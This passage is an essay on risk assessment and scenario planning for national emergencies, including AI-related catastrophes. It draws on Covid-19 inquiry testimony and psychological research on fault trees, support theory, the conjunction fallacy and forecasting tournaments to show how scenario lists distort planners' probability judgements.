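David Alexander, an expert witness to the Covid-19 inquiry, distinguished *compound risk*, in which separate emergencies make each other worse, from *cascading risk*, in which one emergency causes the next. The response to an emergency can become part of a cascade, as it did during Covid-19. A government that closes businesses to slow a disease may have to borrow heavily to support people, and may then be unable to pay for other health care. Britain's economy shrank by 25 per cent between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown. Officials recognised two years later that they had never fully assessed the risks of such measures.

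British officials have since begun to study connections between risks. The 2026 register contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios. But 87 risks form 3,741 pairs (87 × 86 ÷ 2) and more than 100,000 groups of three, so nobody could write a scenario for every combination. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience suggests examining a scenario in which an attack on a NATO member coincides with cyberattacks on Britain's electricity and telephone networks and the release of a biological agent in London. Officials would learn a great deal from such an exercise, but it would cover only one combination.

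A better starting point is to find failures that would spread widely whatever caused them. A national power cut quickly affects water, fuel and communications, and planners do not need to know whether the cause was an AI, a storm or a faulty switch. Simple arithmetic shows why it helps to stop failures from spreading. If each crisis causes on average m others, and each of those does the same, the expected total from one initial crisis is

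1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1 / (1 − m), for m below 1.

If each crisis directly triggers an average of 0.8 others (m = 0.8), one crisis leads to five in total, including the first. If backup generators and separate communications lowered m to 0.6, the total would be 2.5. Reducing the spread by a quarter would halve the number of crises, even if nobody had predicted which would come first. Real crises differ in size and do not spread at a constant rate, so this calculation shows only why the effect could be large.

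### Putting a probability on the unknown

Critics objected that no list of scenarios could ever be complete. Kaplan and Garrick replied that analysts could end the list with a *residual category* for scenarios nobody has thought of, and give it a probability like any other. They also pointed out that every alternative has unknown dangers of its own, so the possibility of an unforeseen accident is not enough to rule out nuclear power.

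Their method uses Bayes' theorem, which shows how evidence should change a probability. The evidence is that no unlisted disaster has happened so far. Suppose planners think that unlisted AI catastrophes are equally likely to be frequent, with a 10 per cent chance each year, or rare, with a 0.1 per cent chance. Before looking at any evidence, they would put next year's chance at about 5 per cent. After four years without such a catastrophe, the probability that they are frequent is

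(0.5 × 0.9⁴) / (0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.999⁴) = 0.40, or 40 per cent.

The chance for next year is then 0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 0.1%, or about 4 per cent. After a hundred quiet years it would be about 0.1 per cent. But planners who had started with only a 10 per cent probability that such catastrophes were frequent would put next year's chance at 0.8 per cent after the same four years. These figures are invented, but they show how much the estimate depends on the initial guess when there is little experience to go on.

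The method suits nuclear power better than AI, because engineers can combine many years of operating data from many similar reactors. AI has a short history, and years without a catastrophe from weak models are poor evidence about much stronger ones.

Kaplan and Garrick's evidence also has a built-in bias. They explain that the number of unlisted disasters is always zero because analysts add any new kind of disaster to the list once it has happened. After Covid-19, British officials added broader pandemic scenarios, so by this count their new list had missed nothing. Counting how often an emergency was missing from the list at the time would be more informative. If a government found that its planners had not listed 3 of 20 past serious emergencies, it could expect roughly 15 per cent of future ones to be unlisted too, though the share might well be higher for AI.

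A good estimate of the risk from unlisted catastrophes could help a government decide how much of its budget to keep for emergencies it has not named, though not which preparations to make for them.

### More versions of each danger

Hallett wants a pandemic strategy to cover diseases that kill anywhere from 0.01 per cent to 10 per cent or more of the people who catch them. For each scenario, officials would list possible measures with their benefits and side effects. Ministers could then compare a lockdown, limited restrictions and advice to the public before they had to choose.

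This need not take as much work as Hammond feared. Suppose the plan for an attack on the water supply assumes that the attackers use a paid AI account, that the telephones work, that only one region loses water, and that staff notice the intruders within a day. Planners would have 16 versions if they considered every combination of right and wrong assumptions, but only five, including the original, if they changed one assumption at a time. They could then write a full scenario only for versions that need something the existing plan lacks.

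Planners preparing for influenza might have asked what the government would do if it could stop the disease from spreading. That question could have led them to consider large-scale testing and contact tracing. But changing one assumption at a time misses problems that appear only when two assumptions are wrong together, so planners should also test a few combinations that seem especially dangerous. Adding more versions of a scenario also cannot prepare planners for a danger that nobody has named.

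### Preparing without the right guess

The remaining option is to build capacity that would help in many emergencies. Christopher Wormald, the most senior official in the health department when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that Britain had relied too much on plans. The department now puts more weight on capabilities it can combine to suit whatever disease appears. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser at the time, agreed that nobody could prepare a specific response for every possibility. The UK Government also prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services, and maintains stockpiles and expert teams for them.

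Barak proposes measures of this kind for AI. He would improve researchers' ability to understand and control AI systems, strengthen computer security, and monitor orders for synthetic DNA. He would also give the bodies that oversee governments access to strong AI and spread the economic benefits widely. Some of these measures could help even against a hot mess, because people who trust their institutions and have not lost their incomes are less likely to demand sudden policy changes.

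But "ready for flu, ready for anything" was also a promise of general capacity, and Hammond's office had relied on adapting what it had. Planners can easily claim flexibility before an emergency, when the claim is hard to disprove. The scenarios used to draw up a supposedly general list can also skew it towards what planners fear, as happened with terrorism in America. Spare capacity also costs money every year, and British health and social care was running near or beyond its limits before Covid-19.

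The Cabinet Office is working with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a promising pilot that assesses how well the country could respond to a broader range of scenarios. The academy argued in its 2021 review that likelihood should not be the main basis for setting priorities, because it is often so uncertain. The pilot could reveal that Britain has no substitute for some equipment or expertise, even if officials disagree about which emergency will require it.

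General capacity also has limits. Stockpiled water would not restore people's influence over their institutions, and emergency teams could not reverse human extinction. Governments still have to name those dangers and try to prevent them.

For emergencies a country could survive, the best test of flexibility is a scenario its planners have not prepared for. An outside group could choose a different scenario each year and keep it secret until the exercise begins. The people who wrote the plans should not choose it, because experiments have found that people often fail to notice when important causes are missing from a list.

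## How scenario work changes people's judgement

People who work from a list of dangers tend to forget what the list leaves out. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a 1978 experiment in which the three psychologists tested this by showing students a fault tree of the reasons a car might not start. Some students saw a tree with six main causes and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Others saw a tree with three of the six causes missing. All the students estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch would account for.

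| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Short tree (29 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 |
| Starting system | 20 | not shown |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 |
| Ignition system | 14 | not shown |
| Engine | 8 | 12 |
| Mischief | 5 | not shown |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 |

Students with the short tree should have put 47 failures under "all other problems", because that branch also had to cover the starting system, the ignition and mischief. They put 14 there and gave most of the rest to the battery and the fuel system. A third group, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, put 23 failures under "other" instead of 61.

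Expertise helped only a little. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience put 22 failures under "other", when the answers of colleagues who saw the full tree implied 44. The two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics, so these figures are rough. Mechanics regularly see cars that won't start. People planning for AI catastrophes have no such experience, and would probably find it even harder to notice a missing branch.

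In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall. A short list of dangers can therefore make the total danger look smaller.

### Why the missing branches are forgotten

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that the credibility of a tree's supposed origin explained none of the error. They varied that credibility to test whether people were trusting whoever drew the tree, since it is reasonable to assume that causes an expert leaves out don't matter much.

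The main cause was *availability*, how easily something comes to mind. People think of few causes that are not in front of them, so they underestimate how many there are. Ambiguity made the error worse. A loose cable could count as a battery fault or a starting-system fault, so someone who saw no branch for the starting system might put it under the battery. Lists of AI dangers with overlapping categories have the same weakness.

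Dividing a branch has the opposite effect to removing one. The original paper, *Fault Trees* by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, reports that people thought a cause more important when the tree showed it as two branches. A planner who divides cyberattacks into attacks on the water supply and attacks on the electricity supply, but leaves pandemics as one entry, may therefore make cyberattacks look more important without any new evidence.

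### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained these results in *Support Theory* (1994). In ordinary probability theory, an event has the same probability however anyone describes it. According to support theory, people judge descriptions instead of events. Each description A has a degree of support s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A rather than its alternative B is

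P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If A₁ and A₂ are the separate ways in which A could happen, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Spelling out the possibilities, or *unpacking* them, usually increases their total support. In an invented example, a minister gives "a serious AI attack on essential services" a support of 20 and "no such attack" a support of 80, and so puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent. An adviser then asks about attacks on water, electricity or hospitals, which have supports of 10, 12 and 8. The total support for an attack is now 30, so the judged probability rises to 30/110, or 27 per cent. If the adviser had instead listed all the ways an attack could fail, the judged probability would have fallen.

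Doctors make this kind of error with patients. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and for "none of the above", which received 50 per cent on average. The others were given three more named diagnoses. These three and "none of the above" together received 69 per cent, although they covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above".

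The team also asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, die later within a year, live for between one and ten years, or live longer than that. Only one of these could happen, but the average probabilities added up to 164 per cent. The excess disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Medical students gave a patient a 78 per cent chance of surviving his stay in hospital, and other students gave him a 21 per cent chance of dying there, which add up to 99 per cent.

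Unpacking can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students a description of a woman with fever and a headache. Twenty per cent recommended a brain scan when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and 32 per cent did when it also named four more serious conditions. The experiment doesn't show which group made the better decision. Even if planners avoid probabilities, the list they choose may still affect which preparations officials ask for.

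### Why a detailed story seems likelier

The theft of an AI model followed by an attack on a water company cannot be more likely than an attack on a water company, because it is only one way such an attack could happen. For any two events, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). But people often judge the more detailed story to be more likely, an error called the *conjunction fallacy*.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found this error among 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. Two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone, but the average estimate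 was 0.47 per cent for both events and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone.

Students made a similar mistake about floods. One group put the chance of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2 per cent on average. Another group put the chance of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1 per cent.

The best-known example concerns Linda, an outspoken woman who studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Of 142 students, 85 per cent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. They may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman checked this by asking 119 others to rate the two statements separately on a scale, and 82 per cent still gave the combination a higher rating. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the forecasting questions,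 because nobody saw both versions. But Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, so their results don't show how common it is in ordinary planning.

The flood experiment also does not show which estimate was wrong. Some students may not have thought of earthquakes until the question mentioned one. If so, the detail reminded them of a real danger, and the estimate for floods of every kind was too low. Naming a pathway can similarly make a danger look too likely, or correct an estimate that was too low because nobody had thought of that pathway.

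### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political experts' forecasts for almost 20 years and put some of those experts through scenario exercises. He describes consultants who ask clients "to imagine a wider range of futures than they normally would" (quoted in Econlib, 2006). The consultants say this makes people less overconfident.

In an exercise described in Collins' review, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, experts estimated how likely Canada was to break up. Their probabilities for this simple question added up to 1, as they should. They then considered more detailed futures that combined election results, the outcome of a referendum in Quebec, the state of the economy and how bitter the dispute became. Only one of these futures could happen, but their probabilities added up to 1.58 on average.

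The most open-minded experts did worst. Tetlock called experts "foxes" if they drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily, and "hedgehogs" if they fitted events into one big theory. Foxes were usually the better forecasters, but their probabilities for the detailed futures added up to 2.09 instead of 1, probably because they found it easier to imagine each future coming true. When they adjusted their answers to add up to 1, they did not get back to their original estimates, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

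The exercise confused the foxes without making the hedgehogs more open-minded, a poor result for a method meant to broaden people's thinking. But Tetlock asked for a probability for every scenario, whereas some scenario planners, such as Shell's, refused to give them. His result is a reason not to calculate probabilities from a set of stories, but it is less relevant to using the stories to look for weaknesses in a plan.

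### How a long chain hides a danger

People tend to overestimate the probability of a vivid story when they read it as a whole, but analysts who break it into steps and multiply the probabilities can underestimate it. If a pathway has four steps, each with a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole chain is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent.

A second analyst wants more detail and divides each step in two. They are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so they give each of the eight smaller steps 70 per cent as well. The result is 0.7⁸, or about 6 per cent. With 16 steps it would be 0.3 per cent, and a minister might ignore the danger even though only the number of steps had changed. To agree with the first analyst, the second should have given each of the eight steps about 84 per cent, because 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7.

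A single chain is also only one route to a catastrophe. If there were ten independent routes like the eight-step one, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − (1 − 0.7⁸)¹⁰, or about 45 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios lead people to rate an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps above an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. The multiplication that critics applied to *AI 2027* is right for that exact story, but it would greatly understate the chance of disaster if many other stories ended the same way.

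Planners can't count on these errors to cancel out. A group might exaggerate the risk of the cyberattack it has rehearsed, multiply its estimate for loss of control down to almost nothing, and leave a third danger off its list. Even if its estimate of the total risk were right, it would divide its money wrongly among the dangers.

### Whether scenario work improves forecasts

The best controlled evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2013. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned forecasters in the first year to scenario training, probability training or no training. The training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures and draw decision trees. Probability training taught them to start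 from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates.

Mellers and colleagues scored the forecasts with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Answering 50 per cent to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The table shows some average scores from the first year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Forecasters | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
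|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, question's first week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone, question's last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| In teams, question's first week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| In teams, question's last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Scenario training improved accuracy overall, but probability training improved it more. The researchers kept only probability training for the second year. Working in a team generally made a bigger difference than either kind of training.

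This seems to contradict Tetlock's exercise, although Tetlock also helped run the tournament. The results probably differ because the scenario training also included warnings about errors it might cause, such as giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1, telling inconsistent stories, and predicting too much change. The experiment can't separate the effect of these warnings from the effect of imagining more futures. Its questions also stayed open for only about three months on average, so it is weak evidence about forecasts of AI over a decade.

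### Whether it improves decisions

Many planners would say that scenarios don't need to be accurate forecasts. According to CNAS, a security think tank in Washington, scenario planning in national security is meant to inspire creative thinking without assessing how likely the scenarios are (CNAS, 2017). Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but object to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

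Showing that scenarios lead to better decisions is much harder. An experiment can measure whether scenario work reduces *framing bias*, the tendency to be swayed by how a choice is worded. For example, people may prefer a programme that "saves 90 per cent" to an identical one that "loses 10 per cent". But someone who resists this bias in a classroom may still write a bad plan for a power cut. Participants' ratings of their own decisions may reflect only that they enjoyed the exercise.

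Company performance is a more practical measure but a less reliable one. A company that can afford a scenario team probably has other advantages, so higher profits would not show that the scenarios worked. Shell's history is hard to interpret for the same reason.

A fair test of scenario work would need random assignment. Half of a group of water companies could work through scenarios while the rest spent the same number of hours on ordinary emergency planning. Judges who didn't know which companies had used scenarios would then time how long each took to restore supplies in the same surprise drill. The hours would need to be equal because any careful thought about emergencies might help.

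### Correcting the errors

Small changes in how planners ask for estimates can prevent many conjunction errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. In the original version, 65 per cent of students gave a higher figure for the second group, which cannot be larger than the first.

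| Version of the question | Students who made the error |
|---|---|
| Percentages | 65% |
| Percentages, after estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
| Numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100 men, after estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

A planner could ask in how many of 100 possible futures attackers cut off the water supply, and in how many of those they use a stolen AI model. This may work less well for AI, because nobody can count possible futures the way they can count survey respondents.

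Planners should also ask for an estimate of the total probability before anyone sees the scenarios. Officials might put the chance of a serious AI attack at 10 per cent, then give estimates for four mutually exclusive kinds of attack that add up to 16 per cent. If one of the four is a danger they had overlooked, the total should rise, and scaling all four down proportionally would be a mistake. If none is new, they have more reason to trust the original 10 per cent, just as Tetlock's foxes would have done better to keep their simple estimates.

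Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities described in similar detail. A team that spells out three ways an attack could succeed should therefore spell out three ways it could fail, such as engineers noticing the intruders or running the pumps by hand.

Adding a line for "everything else" is not enough, because the students with the short fault tree had one and still gave it far too little weight. People could write down their own causes before they see the planners' list, and someone outside the team could count how many are missing from the list. This should help if availability is the main problem. But unpacking "everything else" into many vivid possibilities could also make that category look too likely.

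### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a *premortem*, people imagine that their plan has already failed and explain why. Staff at a water company might imagine that their city went without water for a week even though every engineer had practised running the pumps. Someone might suggest that the engineers couldn't reach the pumping station because the traffic lights had failed.

The idea is plausible, and research on a related technique offers some support. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) studied the effect of considering reasons one's answers might be wrong. Mellers and colleagues list this technique among the promising ways to improve probability estimates. But inventing a story about a failed plan is a different task from questioning an answer, and Collins warns that premortems, like Tetlock's scenarios, might make some forecasters worse. It seems safer to use a premortem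 to find a weak barrier than to estimate how likely the barrier is to fail.

### Joining scenarios to forecasts

Planners can also use scenarios to choose which questions matter enough to forecast. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) describes an approach in which people first imagine several futures and then put probabilities on events that might lead to them. Planners can later score these forecasts against what happened.

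The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a version called a *conditional tree*. Experts estimate the chance of a distant catastrophe, then say how that estimate would change if some earlier event did or did not happen. Take an expert who sees a 10 per cent chance that an AI-assisted attack will cause a long national power cut by 2035. The expert is considering two questions about events before 2028, with invented probabilities:

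| Event before 2028 | Chance of the event | Chance of the power cut if it happens | Chance if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents reach the controls of a British power company | 30% | 24% | 4% |
| A new model passes a harder hacking test | 90% | 10.5% | 5.5% |

Both rows are consistent with the original estimate. In the first, for example, 0.3 × 24% + 0.7 × 4% = 10%. But the first question is much more useful, because either answer would change the expert's estimate considerably. On the second question, the expert already expects a model to pass the test and would learn little if it did.

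The method can also clarify a disagreement. If a sceptic would move to 20 per cent after such an intrusion, and a more worried colleague would drop to 5 per cent if none occurred, then learning whether one occurred would bring them closer together. If neither would change their estimate, their disagreement is about something else and they should look for a better question. The institute also regularly asks a standing panel of AI experts for forecasts, which makes it possible to check whose short-term expectations were right.

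Scoring can test only part of each tree, however. By 2028 we will know whether AI agents reached the power company's controls, but not whether the chance of a long power cut rose to 24 per cent. Even when long-range forecasts can be scored, it can take decades. *Long range subjective probability* scores forecasts about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons that experts made in 1988 and 1997, some of which could not be checked until 2022.
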